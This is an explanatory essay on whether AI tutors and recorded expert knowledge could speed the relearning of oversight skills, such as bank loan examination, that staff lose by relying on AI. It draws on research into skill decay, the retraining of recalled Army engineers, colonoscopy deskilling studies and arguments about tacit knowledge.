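# Whether AI Tutoring and Codified Knowledge Could Speed the Relearning of Lost Oversight Skills

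## The proposal, the objections and the basic terms

Oversight bodies check other people's work. Bank supervisors examine how banks lend, audit offices examine public accounts, and appeal courts examine the rulings of lower courts. They all depend on oversight skill, which is the ability to find what is wrong with another party's work or system without relying on that party's own account. Staff build this skill largely by doing the checking themselves. AI systems now do a growing share of that checking, and staff who rely on them for years may lose the ability to check work without AI or to notice the AI's mistakes.

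One reply to this worry is that the lost skills would be quick to relearn. AI can both do the work and teach it, so an agency could record what its experts know while it still employs them, and later use an AI tutor to bring its staff back up to standard. The reply matters for policy because an agency has less reason to keep its staff in practice today if it accepts this argument.

### How far supervisors already rely on AI

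The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area. In 2025 it upgraded Athena, its platform for analysing text, with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. According to the ECB's annual report on supervisory activities (2026), supervisors can now use Athena to summarise text and retrieve information, and have AI assistants for data queries and document reviews. The ECB expects such tools to let supervisors concentrate on "judgement-based decisions", which assumes that people keep their judgement after they stop doing the reading that formed it.

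Surveys give different figures for how many financial supervisors use AI. Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* reports that about three-quarters of supervisory authorities used AI in 2026, up from 24.2% a year earlier, but only 35 institutions supplied data. Central Banking's *Supervision Benchmarks 2026* reports that authorities use it most for summarising and preparing documents, and that 45.7% use it for data analysis. A larger survey of 130 regulators, described in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services*, found that 48% were still exploring AI or not using it. The two results may be closer than they look, since an authority trying out a summarising tool could count as a user in one survey and an explorer in the other.

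### An invented bank supervisor

None of these bodies is known to have lost its skills, so this example uses an invented mid-sized national bank supervisor. Its examiners used to review credit files, as real inspectors do (an ECB newsletter of August 2026 mentions guidance on how large a sample they should take). An examiner would pick a sample of a bank's loans, read each file, and decide whether the bank had judged the borrower correctly. One file might concern a property developer who has paid interest on time for three years and whose loan the bank rates as sound. A good examiner asks where the money came from, and finds that the same bank lent the developer the cash for every payment.

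In this invented agency, an AI has read the files and drafted the findings for eight years, while examiners have edited and signed the drafts. Then a bank fails holding hundreds of such loans, all of which the AI had passed. The head of supervision now wants examiners who can review a file on their own.

The agency has lost expertise in three ways. Its veterans read hundreds of files before the AI arrived and have read almost none since. Their skill has atrophied, meaning they once had it and have partly lost it through lack of use. The newer examiners joined after the change and have only ever edited drafts, so they have no earlier skill to relearn. Several of the best examiners have retired, and the agency no longer has whatever they knew that nobody wrote down.

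These losses call for different repairs. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, reserves the word "de-skilling" for the veterans' loss and says it is, at least in principle, the most straightforward to repair, by restoring the practice that AI displaced. It is also the easiest to see, because there are earlier assessments to compare with. For example, *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that when endoscopists who had grown used to AI worked without it, their detection rate for precancerous lesions fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The same comparison can't be made for examiners who never worked unaided.

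The agency could try to hire replacements for the retired experts. Lovett (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, points out that recruitment moves deep expertise between employers but cannot produce it on demand. If every supervisor handed its files to an AI at about the same time, there may be nobody to hire. Lovett predicts depletion on that scale, but nobody has yet observed it.

### Tutors, assistants and tests

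An AI assistant does all or part of a task for the user, while an AI tutor has the learner do the task and provides problems, hints and feedback. The same language model can serve as either, depending on its configuration. An assistant given the developer's file would flag the circular payments and draft the finding. A tutor would have the examiner write a finding first and, if it missed the circular payments, suggest tracing the source of one payment.

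A single product can be both a tutor and an assistant. *AI Mentor Platform* (Miranda, 2026) proposes a system for government staff, including inspectors and regulators. The system would tutor trainees through simulated inspections in which they must classify findings, cite regulations and justify their risk ratings, and it would schedule drills on whatever they kept getting wrong. It would also assist inspectors during real inspections by "quietly checking coverage and flagging overlooked items". Inspectors who expect the system to flag what they overlook have less reason to look for it themselves.

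Codification means turning what experts know into a form others can use without them, such as rules, worked cases, recordings or software. The invented agency might write a checklist, keep old files annotated by a retiring examiner, or build a tutor's hints from both. Codification may miss some of what experts know because it is tacit knowledge, which people use but have not stated and sometimes cannot state.

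An unaided test measures how well people perform without the AI. The agency could switch off the AI, give examiners twenty old files with known faults and count the faults they find. Ordinary work output can't replace this test. According to Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026), a memo that a junior analyst wrote with heavy AI help looks the same as one the analyst wrote alone, so an employer who looks only at memos cannot tell who has learned anything.

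Rebuild time is the period from the decision to restore a lost capability until the organisation can exercise it unaided. It includes steps such as hiring, and the training course may be only a small part of it.

### The proposal in six premises

No one seems to have published the whole proposal, but its parts have advocates. Brookings names the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and the online-teaching organisation Khan Academy as forceful proponents of the AI tutor. Their hope goes back to a finding some forty years ago by the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom that one-to-one tutoring beat group teaching by about two standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread). Miranda comes closest to applying the idea to oversight, and promises that inspectors will reach safe, independent performance significantly faster. Miranda is an executive of APV, the company proposing the platform,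 and the paper reports no trial.

Others argue for recording what experienced workers know. In ICMA's *Protecting Institutional Knowledge*, an article for local-government managers, Pirnejad says that up to 40% of the government workforce is at or near retirement age, and the article presents AI as a way to capture their experience before they leave. Burns (2026) goes further in an opinion column, *Tomorrow, we'll search experience*, arguing that AI overturns the old assumption that firms can do almost nothing to preserve tacit knowledge. Christine Elliott, Megan Cluver and Joe Mariani of the consultancy Deloitte say that experienced benefits officers who work with AI notice what its output leaves out. They suggest that software could record when the officers step in, so that teachers could build lessons around those moments.

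Put together, the proposal rests on six premises:

1. People relearn a lost skill faster than they learned it the first time. The veterans should get back to standard in a fraction of the time they originally took.
2. An agency can capture expert judgement. Somebody can find out from the best examiners, before they retire, what made them suspicious of the developer's file.
3. A tutor can pass that judgement on faster than experience does. An examiner might meet a loan like the developer's once in two years of real reviews, but ten times in a week of exercises.
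4. The gain survives removal of the AI. Examiners who do well with a tutor's hints also do well with only the file in front of them.
5. Staff taught this way can still check the AI. They catch the mistakes in its drafts, including mistakes the tutor would make too.
6. Training is what holds up the rebuild. If the agency needs two years to hire people and agree new procedures, a course that runs twice as fast saves little.

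The veterans need the fewest of these premises. If old skills come back quickly, they can practise on old files without a tutor or recorded expertise, and may need little more than time. To prevent skill loss, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) similarly recommend in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who oversee AI should regularly do the underlying task without it. The newer examiners gain nothing from the first premise and depend on the next four. A quick recovery among veterans would therefore be weak evidence that their junior colleagues could catch up. The retired experts matter because of the second premise, but the agency has to record most of what experts know before they retire.

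### The Brookings plan for AI that teaches

Brookings returned to the subject on July 20, 2026 with *Repaying the inheritance*, which proposes "pedagogical AI", meaning systems that support a learner's own effort instead of replacing it. Brookings accepts that developers could build such systems but doubts that the market will supply enough of them, because instant answers are more profitable than hard practice. It therefore recommends that governments require pedagogical AI in their contracts when they buy AI for schools, universities and training institutions. The systems would have to guide learners without giving them the answers and make them struggle productively. Buyers would judge the systems by how much users develop instead of by user satisfaction, the usual measure, which rewards instant answers.

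The plan also calls for AI-free tests before anyone receives a professional credential, and for AI-free periods early in a career. It is modelled on how schools introduced pocket calculators, which pupils got after they had learned arithmetic by hand and knew enough to recognise a wrong answer. Brookings wants stricter sequencing for AI, partly because a calculator is reliable within its domain, while AI can give wrong answers that sound confident. A pupil with a calculator also still has to work out that a problem calls for subtraction, whereas a language model does that step as well as the calculation.

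Brookings offers no trial results for any of this. Its plan, however, is to put the safeguards in place before the skills are lost rather than wait and rebuild them later, on the ground that agencies will by then have less of the institutional knowledge that rebuilding requires. By that reasoning, the hypothetical supervisor, eight years in, would be starting late.

### The two objections

The tacit-knowledge objection challenges the premises that an agency can capture expert judgement (2) and that a tutor can pass it on faster than experience does (3). It draws on the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who held that people know more than they can tell. Lovett applies this to AI, arguing that catching a subtle error in an AI's output takes deep knowledge of the field, much of which AI "cannot itself transmit". *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) builds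 an economic model on the same concern. In the model, automating entry-level tasks raises output at once, but younger workers then acquire fewer tacit skills, which can slow growth in the long run. Deloitte also says that tacit knowledge "can be difficult to transfer". Its example is the F-1 rocket engine of the Moon programme, which engineers cannot recreate from the surviving blueprints because nobody formally recorded key steps of the hand assembly.

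There is some evidence the other way. Brookings summarises a study of 5,000 customer service agents by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, in which novice and low-skilled agents became 34% more productive with an AI that had picked up the habits of the best agents. So software can absorb at least some expertise that nobody wrote down. But the 34% measures what the agents did with the AI's help, not how much they learned themselves.

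The dependence objection disputes premise 4, that the gain survives removal of the AI, and premise 5, that staff can still check the AI. Mitchell and colleagues summarize the general worry as "Oversight degrades the overseer." *Brainrot* (2026) extends it to retraining, arguing that people who learn new skills with generative AI's help can end up less able to answer technical questions about those skills and less able to see the AI's limits, while trusting it more. This combination is especially bad for an examiner whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes. *The AI Expertise Paradox*, a commentary in Issues in Science and Technology, attributes the problem to skipped effort, arguing that tools that let novices perform like experts also make them less likely to become experts.

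Much of this concerns assistants, and a defender of the proposal can fairly answer that tutors are different, but only if people use them as tutors. Brookings accepts the principle but reports, from its author's experience as a university professor, that students treat the systems they have as "answer engines". *Do AI tutors empower or enslave learners?* (2025) finds that students' performance tends to fall when AI help ends, and that they often fail to regain full autonomy even when the AI came with prompts to monitor their own thinking. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) takes a milder view of the earlier research. It concludes that help that withholds answers can prevent the losses, but that the research had not yet shown learners doing better than people without AI. If preventing losses is the most a tutor can do, it would be harmless but of no use to the proposal, which needs tutoring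 to be faster than ordinary practice.

Shared error also makes the AI harder to check. A shared error is a fault that both the AI and the person checking it miss for the same reason. In the Cambridge survey, OpenAI was the most-used model provider among both industry respondents (76%) and regulators (48%). A bank could therefore prepare its loan files with a model from the same family as those its supervisor uses to draft findings and train examiners.

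No study appears to have directly tested using AI to retrain oversight staff, and Lovett lists "AI-mediated mentorship" among the open empirical questions. The evidence on the six premises comes from technicians, students, soldiers and clinicians. Many of them learn quickly whether they were right, because the equipment works again or the exercise has an answer key. A loan examiner, by contrast, may wait years to find out whether a borrower defaults.

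## How relearning a lost skill differs from learning it the first time

The first premise, that people relearn a lost skill faster than they learned it, has the longest research history of the six. The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured the effect on himself and published the results in 1885. He memorised lists of nonsense syllables until he could recite them without a mistake, let some time pass, and then memorised the same lists again. The less time he needed on the second occasion, the more he must have kept. He expressed this as relearning savings, the share of the original time that he no longer needed:

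savings = (first-learning time − relearning time) ÷ first-learning time

Suppose a veteran at the invented bank supervision agency once needed 400 hours of practice before she could find nine in ten faults without help. After eight years of editing AI drafts, she needs 100 hours to reach that standard again. Her savings are (400 − 100) ÷ 400, or 75%. If she needed the full 400 hours again, her savings would be zero, and if habits she had picked up since then slowed her down, they could be negative. To calculate savings, the agency has to apply the same standard both times and know how long she took at first.

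### Why people can fail a test and still relearn quickly

When an agency switches off its AI, a veteran might find three faults in ten, no more than a new recruit does. She could still need only a quarter of the recruit's practice to reach the standard. One explanation is that much forgetting is a failure of retrieval, where what she learned is still in memory but she can't recall it until practice gives her the right cues.

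*Two case studies of very long-term retention* (Maxcey, Shiffrin and colleagues, 2021) describes two extreme examples, both involving the paper's own authors. In 1954 Richard Atkinson learned fixed sequences of adjectives for his doctoral experiments, and knew them well enough to score people's spoken answers as they gave them. Sixty-seven years later he learned new lists in which half the words kept their old order and half were scrambled. On each run through a list, he correctly recalled an average of 2.9 of the words in their old order and 1.6 of the scrambled words. He did not notice that the words came from his dissertation, so asking him what he remembered would probably have revealed nothing.

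The other author, Denis Cousineau, had spent 74 one-hour sessions in 1998 and 1999 searching displays for unfamiliar shapes. After 22 years without practice, he started at roughly the speed he had reached by the twelfth session, and he soon came close to his old best. He then switched to a new set of similar shapes and had to learn again, though he did better than he had as a beginner. Some of the apparent savings can therefore come from knowing how to approach a kind of task, and a simple savings figure doesn't separate this from memory of the task itself.

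Maxcey and colleagues call the Atkinson result anecdotal. Both men had also kept practising one narrow task long after they first got it right. A veteran examiner has had plenty of practice too, but on files that all differed.

### How fast unused skills fade

The largest review of skill loss is *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin* that pools 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. Each effect size is the change in average performance between the end of training and a later test, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of the spread of scores). The loss in accuracy grew by 0.08 standard deviations for each month without practice, and the loss in speed by 0.06. People lost half their gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half their gains in speed after about 13.

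All of these skills have a physical component, so the figures do not transfer directly to reading loan files. The monthly rates also can't continue indefinitely. Over eight years, 0.08 a month would add up to more than seven standard deviations, far more than people usually gain from training.

*Procedural skill retention and decay* also warns researchers to distinguish retention from relearning. People begin to relearn during the test itself, so an average over several attempts combines what they had retained with what they have just relearned. Quick recovery is good news for an agency planning a course, but an examiner who has to judge a file immediately needs to get it right on the first attempt.

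Mental skills seem to fade faster than physical ones. In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) pooled 189 results from 53 articles and found greater loss on cognitive tasks than on physical tasks. Loss was also greater where researchers measured accuracy instead of speed. Overall, the average loss rose from almost nothing immediately after training to 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person after more than a year does worse than about nine in ten people who have just finished training.

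Some earlier researchers expected cognitive skills to last longer than physical ones because people can rehearse decisions in their heads. Arthur and colleagues counted mental rehearsal as practice, so they excluded studies that involved it and predicted that physical skills would last longer without it. Their result therefore applies to people who neither do a task nor rehearse it mentally.

Loan review is a cognitive task that depends on accuracy, and skills with either feature tend to fade faster. However, the same review found that people retain real-world tasks better than tasks invented for a laboratory. It also cites earlier work that identifies overlearning (practice beyond the first success) as probably the most important protection against loss. The veterans have both advantages because they have read hundreds of real files. It is hard to say how these influences balance out over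 eight years, especially since 88% of the review's results came from laboratory studies.

A later experiment, reported in *Decay, Transfer, and the Reacquisition of a Complex Skill* (Arthur, Day and colleagues, 2007), used a more demanding mental task. The researchers trained 192 paid participants for about 17 hours on a naval warfare simulation, then had them stop for eight weeks. Those who had spread their training over more days showed no loss when they returned. Those who had packed it into fewer days did worse on their return, but two sessions later the gap between the groups was no longer statistically significant. The researchers suggest that each break in training may have given people some practice at relearning.

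Eight weeks is a long gap for this field, where many studies test people again within a day, but it is short compared with the eight years at the hypothetical supervisor. Arthur, Day and colleagues offered 76 of the participants optional refresher videos during the break, and only 22 watched them, which gives agencies a reason not to leave refresher practice to individual choice.

### The recalled combat engineers

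The US Army has had to retrain people after much longer gaps. When it called back former soldiers from the Individual Ready Reserve, it started with those who had left most recently, assuming they would need the least retraining. *Reacquisition of Skills by Combat Engineers Mobilized From the Individual Ready Reserve* (Wisher, Kern and colleagues, 1994) tested that assumption during a 1993 exercise in Missouri.

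The main analysis covers 76 combat engineers who had volunteered to return. Half had served at least one full tour of active duty, and the other half had been on active duty only for their three to nine months of initial training. Some had left active duty less than a year earlier, and others more than ten years earlier.

The retraining lasted five days, but fitness tests, rifle practice and general soldiering took up the first two. In the other three days, the soldiers relearned 18 engineering tasks, such as priming explosives, laying and removing mines, and assembling a bridge. They took a written test before and after, and needed 70% to count as proficient. They also performed the tasks in front of instructors right after being taught them.

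After the retraining, 75% of the soldiers who had served a full tour were proficient on the written test, compared with 53% of those with initial training only. The results also depended heavily on aptitude, which the Army measures with a general entrance test. The table splits the 70 soldiers whose aptitude scores are known into two groups, divided at the test's national midpoint.

| Soldiers | Number | Proficient before | Proficient after |
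|---|---|---|---|
| Full tour, higher aptitude | 18 | 78% | 100% |
| Full tour, lower aptitude | 18 | 44% | 50% |
| Initial training only, higher aptitude | 12 | 25% | 83% |
| Initial training only, lower aptitude | 22 | 9% | 36% |

Soldiers who had served a full tour had most of their advantage before the retraining began. On arrival, 61% of them were already proficient, compared with 15% of the others, and the course narrowed the gap from 46 percentage points to 22. Part of the narrowing is arithmetic, because soldiers who were already above the pass mark couldn't cross it during the course. Even so, the study is better evidence that long practice helps people retain a skill than that it helps them relearn it faster.

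Aptitude made a larger difference to the final result. About 93% of the higher-aptitude soldiers ended up proficient, compared with about 43% of the rest. Among lower-aptitude soldiers who had served a full tour, the course brought only one person in eighteen up to proficiency.

In the practical tests, the two service groups did about equally well: soldiers with a full tour completed 85% of the tasks without an error or a prompt, and those with only initial training completed 81%. Before each lesson, the instructors had offered to test anyone who felt ready, but the very few who came forward generally failed. So these soldiers went from being unable or unwilling to attempt a task to mostly doing it without mistakes, often within hours. Relearning savings could produce that pattern, but so could good teaching of simple tasks. The study had no comparison group of people who had never handled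 a mine, and they might have done as well after the same lesson.

Time away from the Army mattered less than its planners had assumed. Wisher and colleagues compared soldiers who had been away for up to two years, two to four years, and more than four years, and found no systematic effect on what the soldiers knew on arrival, how much they gained, or how well they did in the practical tests. But the groups were small, and a separate analysis using the exact number of months linked longer absence to lower written scores after the course.

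Earlier Army research suggests why time away might matter so little. *The Mobilization of Individual Ready Reserve (IRR) Infantrymen During Operation DESERT STORM* (Evans, 1992) cites a finding that recalled soldiers' written job knowledge faded mostly within six months. Every engineer in the 1993 exercise had been away for at least seven months, so most of the loss may already have happened. If judgement fades in the same way, the veterans at the invented supervisor may be little worse off after eight years than after one. This is only a guess, since the Army tested a different kind of skill.

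Savings cannot be calculated from the engineers' study, because nobody had recorded how long these soldiers originally took to learn the tasks. The three days of retraining are not comparable with the months of a full course, because the retraining covered only 18 tasks and the full course covers the whole trade. The retraining also did not help with other tasks, since the average score on questions about them was 48% both before and after. Similarly, retraining a supervisor's examiners on property loans may not restore their skill with shipping loans.

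The soldiers also took their tests during the same week, so the study does not show how much they remembered a month later. Wisher and colleagues doubted that soldiers who had needed many prompts could repeat the task alone, because those soldiers might only have been relying on the instructor. They also warned against applying the results beyond step-by-step procedures. Unlike an engineer priming a charge, who knows what steps to take and in what order, a loan examiner has to notice that there is something to look into.

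### Colonoscopy after routine use of AI

The engineers had stopped doing the work, while the veterans at the invented supervisor stayed in their jobs and let an AI do the reading. Doctors who examine the bowel with a camera are a closer match to those veterans, because they have to notice small growths that are easy to miss, and many now use software that marks suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports the fall in their detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%.

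Four Polish centres introduced the AI software at the end of 2021, as part of a trial that switched it on for some days and off for others. Budzyń and colleagues looked only at examinations done without AI, and compared 795 from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell by 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5.

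The trial randomised the use of AI but not the before-and-after comparison, and something else may have changed between the two periods. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of detecting an adenoma were still about 31% lower in the later period. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, though these were rare in both periods. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers were surprised that the fall was steeper at centres with higher starting rates. Chance could explain some of that, since a centre with an unusually high rate in one three-month period will tend to have a lower rate in the next.

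Critics mostly questioned what the fall meant. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, argued that doctors with a reliable tool may move their attention to other parts of the job, such as inspecting hidden areas of the bowel. They considered this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong, and they recommended regular practice with the AI off. In a reply to this and other letters, three members of the study team said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and that better trials should now test whether the effect is real. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that AI had weakened clinicians' unaided skills.

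It is also unclear whether these doctors had forgotten anything. They were still doing nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI, so they had kept in practice. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* quotes the authors as writing that exposure to such tools can leave clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without them. A lapse in attention might disappear within days of removing the tool, whereas lost knowledge would take longer to rebuild.

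The best evidence on whether such losses reverse is a Norwegian trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more. For experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For less experienced doctors, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its rate before AI.

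Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade once the AI is gone. Their results are compatible with that, but they never measured the doctors' unaided performance during the AI phase, so there may have been no loss to recover from. The experienced doctors found no more with the AI than without it, and may not have relied on it much. Any drop in the first days without AI would also be hard to see in an average over the whole final phase.

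A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found that unaided detection rates did not fall after the software arrived. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious because doctors can improve with experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill caused by AI.

All of these doctors kept examining patients themselves. The closest example of people who had handed over whole tasks for years is a group of accountants whom Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied in 2018. Scientific American reports that the accountants had used an automated accounting system, without AI, for more than a decade. When they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Veterans at the invented supervisory agency could also have forgotten how to do their tasks, but this example doesn't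 show how many hours they would need to recover their skills.

### Who benefits from relearning savings

The first premise is probably true of the veterans. They practised on real cases for years before the AI arrived, and people with that background tend to keep more of their skill. Nobody has measured how much faster people relearn a skill like loan review, so the agency could not responsibly promise a date. It should also expect its veterans to differ widely, as the engineers did, and avoid judging anyone on the first unaided test, because a second test after a few weeks of practice would show much better who is recovering.

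The newer examiners never learned to review a file unaided, which *AI as Teammate* calls "never-skilling". The savings formula can't be applied to them because it requires a first-learning time. They also can't be compared with the military engineers who had only initial training, because those engineers had completed a full course. Editing drafts may have taught the newer examiners the vocabulary and layout of a credit file, which would give them a small head start.

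They may also have learned the wrong lessons. *AI as Teammate* uses the term "mis-skilling" for a flawed skill that looks like a real one. An examiner who has watched the AI pass hundreds of developers because they paid on time may now believe that punctual payment proves a loan is sound. She would have to unlearn that before she could catch circular payments like the developer's.

When experts retire, an agency loses the benefit of their faster relearning. It could copy the Army and keep a list of former examiners willing to come back, since someone who left five years ago may still need less training than a recruit. But the list would get shorter every year, and individual relearning speed does not predict how quickly a whole team would relearn to work together.

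## Why some expert judgement resists being written down

The newer examiners at the invented bank supervisor can learn only what somebody passes on. Once the best examiners have retired, that may be whatever they left in writing. The tacit-knowledge objection is that this writing will leave out much of what made them good.

### Polanyi's claim

In *The Tacit Dimension* (1967), Polanyi used face recognition to show that people know more than they can tell. People can recognize someone they know among a million strangers, but they usually can't say how. Similarly, an examiner may sense that something is wrong with a loan file before she can say what it is.

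Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, asks whether Polanyi's claim means that people can't put everything they know into words at any one time, or that they can never put some of it into words. Only the second reading would limit what an agency can collect, because under the first a patient interviewer could eventually get everything out of an expert.

Thornton also points out that it is hard to show that tacit knowledge is both tacit and knowledge. Spelling out what an expert knows makes it explicit, but it is hard to show that the expert knows anything without spelling it out. An examiner's unexplained suspicion of a property developer might come from expertise or from a dislike of property developers. The agency would have to compare her suspicions with how the loans turned out before it tried to preserve her judgement.

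### Why a rule needs judgement to apply it

The regress argument holds that no written record could be complete because, in the sociologist Harry Collins's words, "Rules can never contain all the rules for their own application." The argument comes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's work on following rules, and Collins illustrates it with the series 2, 4, 6, 8. Asked to continue in the same way, nearly everyone writes 10, 12, 14. But "the same way" allows other answers, and even the rule "add 2" doesn't settle the matter, because someone could add the digit 2 to the end of the last number and write 82, 822, 8222. A further rule could forbid that, but people would have to interpret that rule too.

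Suppose a retiring examiner writes, "Check where the borrower's interest payments come from." A new examiner checks a developer's file, sees that the money came from the developer's account at another bank, and moves on. The agency then tells her to trace each payment to its original source. Now she has to decide what counts as original. It might be the sale of a flat to a cousin, or a loan from a sister company that borrowed from the same bank. The agency can write a rule for each of these, but the new rules will contain words like "related" and "ordinary", and she will have to decide what those words cover.

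The same regress applies to recipes, yet people still cook from them, so it is less damaging than it sounds. Thornton notes that Wittgenstein did not share Collins's pessimism, because people don't necessarily doubt what a rule means just because they could. Regular drivers, for example, have no doubt about what a stop sign means.

Written instructions work among people who share enough practice to read them the same way. Veteran examiners would understand "unusual source of funds" on a checklist much as its author meant it. The examiners who need the checklist are those who have only ever edited AI drafts, and they might read the phrase differently.

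### Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins sorts tacit knowledge by how strongly it resists being made explicit.

Relational tacit knowledge is the easiest kind to write down. People could state it but haven't, often because they don't realise it matters. In the 1970s Collins visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser, and found that no scientist had got one working from written sources alone. One obstacle was the length of a wire. Collins and Thorne explain in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026) that anyone working from the circuit diagram would naturally stand a heavy component on the bench, which made the wire too long for the laser to work. People who had spent time around a working laser copied its layout, with the component hung upside down above the rest, which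 kept the wire short even if they didn't know why that mattered. Scientists later understood the reason and wrote it down.

A bank examiner has plenty of knowledge that she has never written down. She may know that one bank dates its property valuations from when it files them rather than when the surveyor visited, so she always asks for the surveyor's report. She could explain this to a recruit in a minute, if either of them thought to raise it. She may also have useful habits that she has never noticed, such as reading the payment records before the loan officer's summary, which keeps the summary from influencing how she reads them. An interviewer would probably miss that habit, but a trainee at the next desk might copy it.

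Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain. Skilled typists slow down when they think about the rules they learned from. Polanyi worked out a formula for balancing a bicycle that no rider could use, though Collins thinks a robot with fast enough reactions might. Somatic knowledge matters to the doctors in the colonoscopy studies, who steer a camera by hand. It hardly applies to reading loan files, unless a practised eye for figures counts as somatic knowledge.

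Collective tacit knowledge is the hardest kind to write down. It belongs to a community's practice, and people acquire it by taking part. Suppose a struggling developer asks for another year to repay and the bank agrees. The bank may be sensibly giving a sound project more time, or it may be avoiding admitting a loss, and the paperwork can look the same either way. An examiner's judgement depends partly on what her colleagues, other supervisors and the banks currently regard as normal. She learned those norms by arguing about cases with them, and the norms may change after the next property crash.

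Thornton objects that Collins's scheme treats knowledge as less tacit once a machine can do the task, even though a typist's skill doesn't change when somebody builds a typing robot. The objection applies directly to AI. Software that finds circular payments shows that people can spell out that task, but not that anyone has recorded how the retired examiner used to spot them, or that her successor can.

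### What happened when countries copied the bomb

In the best-known study of losing tacit knowledge, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) asked what would happen if countries stopped designing nuclear weapons and the designers had no successors. They concluded that countries starting again would partly have to reinvent the weapons, even if they still had the documents. Nuclear weapons programmes have far more money and better records than any bank supervisor.

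MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* describes interviews with more than forty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories. The designers used computer programs of up to a million lines, but said that even the best left out important physics and that it took experience to know which results to trust. A new designer with a suitable background in physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer tried to put all this knowledge into a secret textbook but failed because the knowledge was "too dynamic".

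Part of the designers' work resembled an examiner's. When factories reported parts with small nicks and scratches, the designers decided which defects mattered. In the late 1980s one laboratory handled about 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each weapon system. Testing every scratched part would have cost too much, so the laboratory relied on people who could tell a harmless scratch from a serious one.

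MacKenzie and Spinardi also looked at countries that tried to copy a working bomb. The Soviet Union had a detailed diagram and description from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but its scientists still took four years, slightly longer than the original American project, and repeated much of the American work. British scientists who had worked on the American bomb wrote a manual from memory, but Britain took five years and changed the design, partly for safety.

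Neither kind of evidence is conclusive. The interviews took place while the laboratories were resisting a ban on nuclear tests, so designers had an interest in saying that computers could not replace tests and experience. MacKenzie replies that the few laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and that the computer specialists did not claim their programs were enough.

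The copying evidence has a different weakness, because a delay shows that a team lacked something but not that it lacked tacit knowledge. Both countries also had to produce the nuclear material, and the British team struggled to get skilled staff released from other work. Some of what the teams lacked might have been ordinary written knowledge from metallurgy or engineering. MacKenzie acknowledges these problems and declines to estimate how long a design should take. Still, the histories show that having the documents saved the copiers much less work than they had hoped.

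The people running later programmes, unlike those running the first, also knew that the task was possible and could hire people with related experience, for instance from nuclear power. A bank supervisor would have similar advantages, because examiners abroad and credit officers inside banks may still be reading files themselves. But if it hired mainly from banks, its new examiners would learn judgement from the industry they are supposed to check.

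The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons for about three years from 1958. Designers who remembered the period told MacKenzie and Spinardi that people came to trust the computer programs more, especially as senior colleagues left. One recalled that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". When testing resumed, a test showed that the laboratories had severely underestimated how ageing affected some weapons. These are recollections from decades later, but they describe a danger for overseers beyond slow relearning. An examiner who has never worked beside someone who distrusts the AI may not realise that she has anything to relearn.

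### How physicists decide what to ignore

Examiners can't follow up every oddity in a file, so much of their skill is knowing what to leave alone. Collins studied this skill in physicists who search for gravitational waves (ripples in space-time). He sent a small group of them a paper in which a physics professor attacked the standard design of their detectors. One of them called the paper professionally done, but the group recognised it as fringe science and chose not to pursue it.

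Collins and Thorne list eight reasons. For example, the physicists had never heard of the journal or the author, who had little record of achievement, and the paper resembled many earlier attacks on relativity. The journal and the paper drew on a suspiciously small circle of authors who cited one another. Collins himself added the reason that the physicists' training had taught them where to direct their attention.

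Collins and Thorne regard these criteria as almost entirely tacit, which seems too strong, because software could look up an author's record or count citations within a small circle. It is harder to judge how many such citations are too many, and Collins and Thorne admit that their own paper, which cites Collins heavily, might fail such a test. The physicists also knew that they might be dismissing an unknown Einstein, and people in their field sometimes consider a wild idea if its author has earned respect. People learn to weigh these things largely by talking in small groups, while language models learn mainly from text.

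Collins and Thorne tested the broader idea that language models succeed where people have already written down an answer, but they did not test the models on the fringe paper. In April 2025 they asked 18 models whether vaccines cause autism, a question with a large and settled literature, and all of them answered no.

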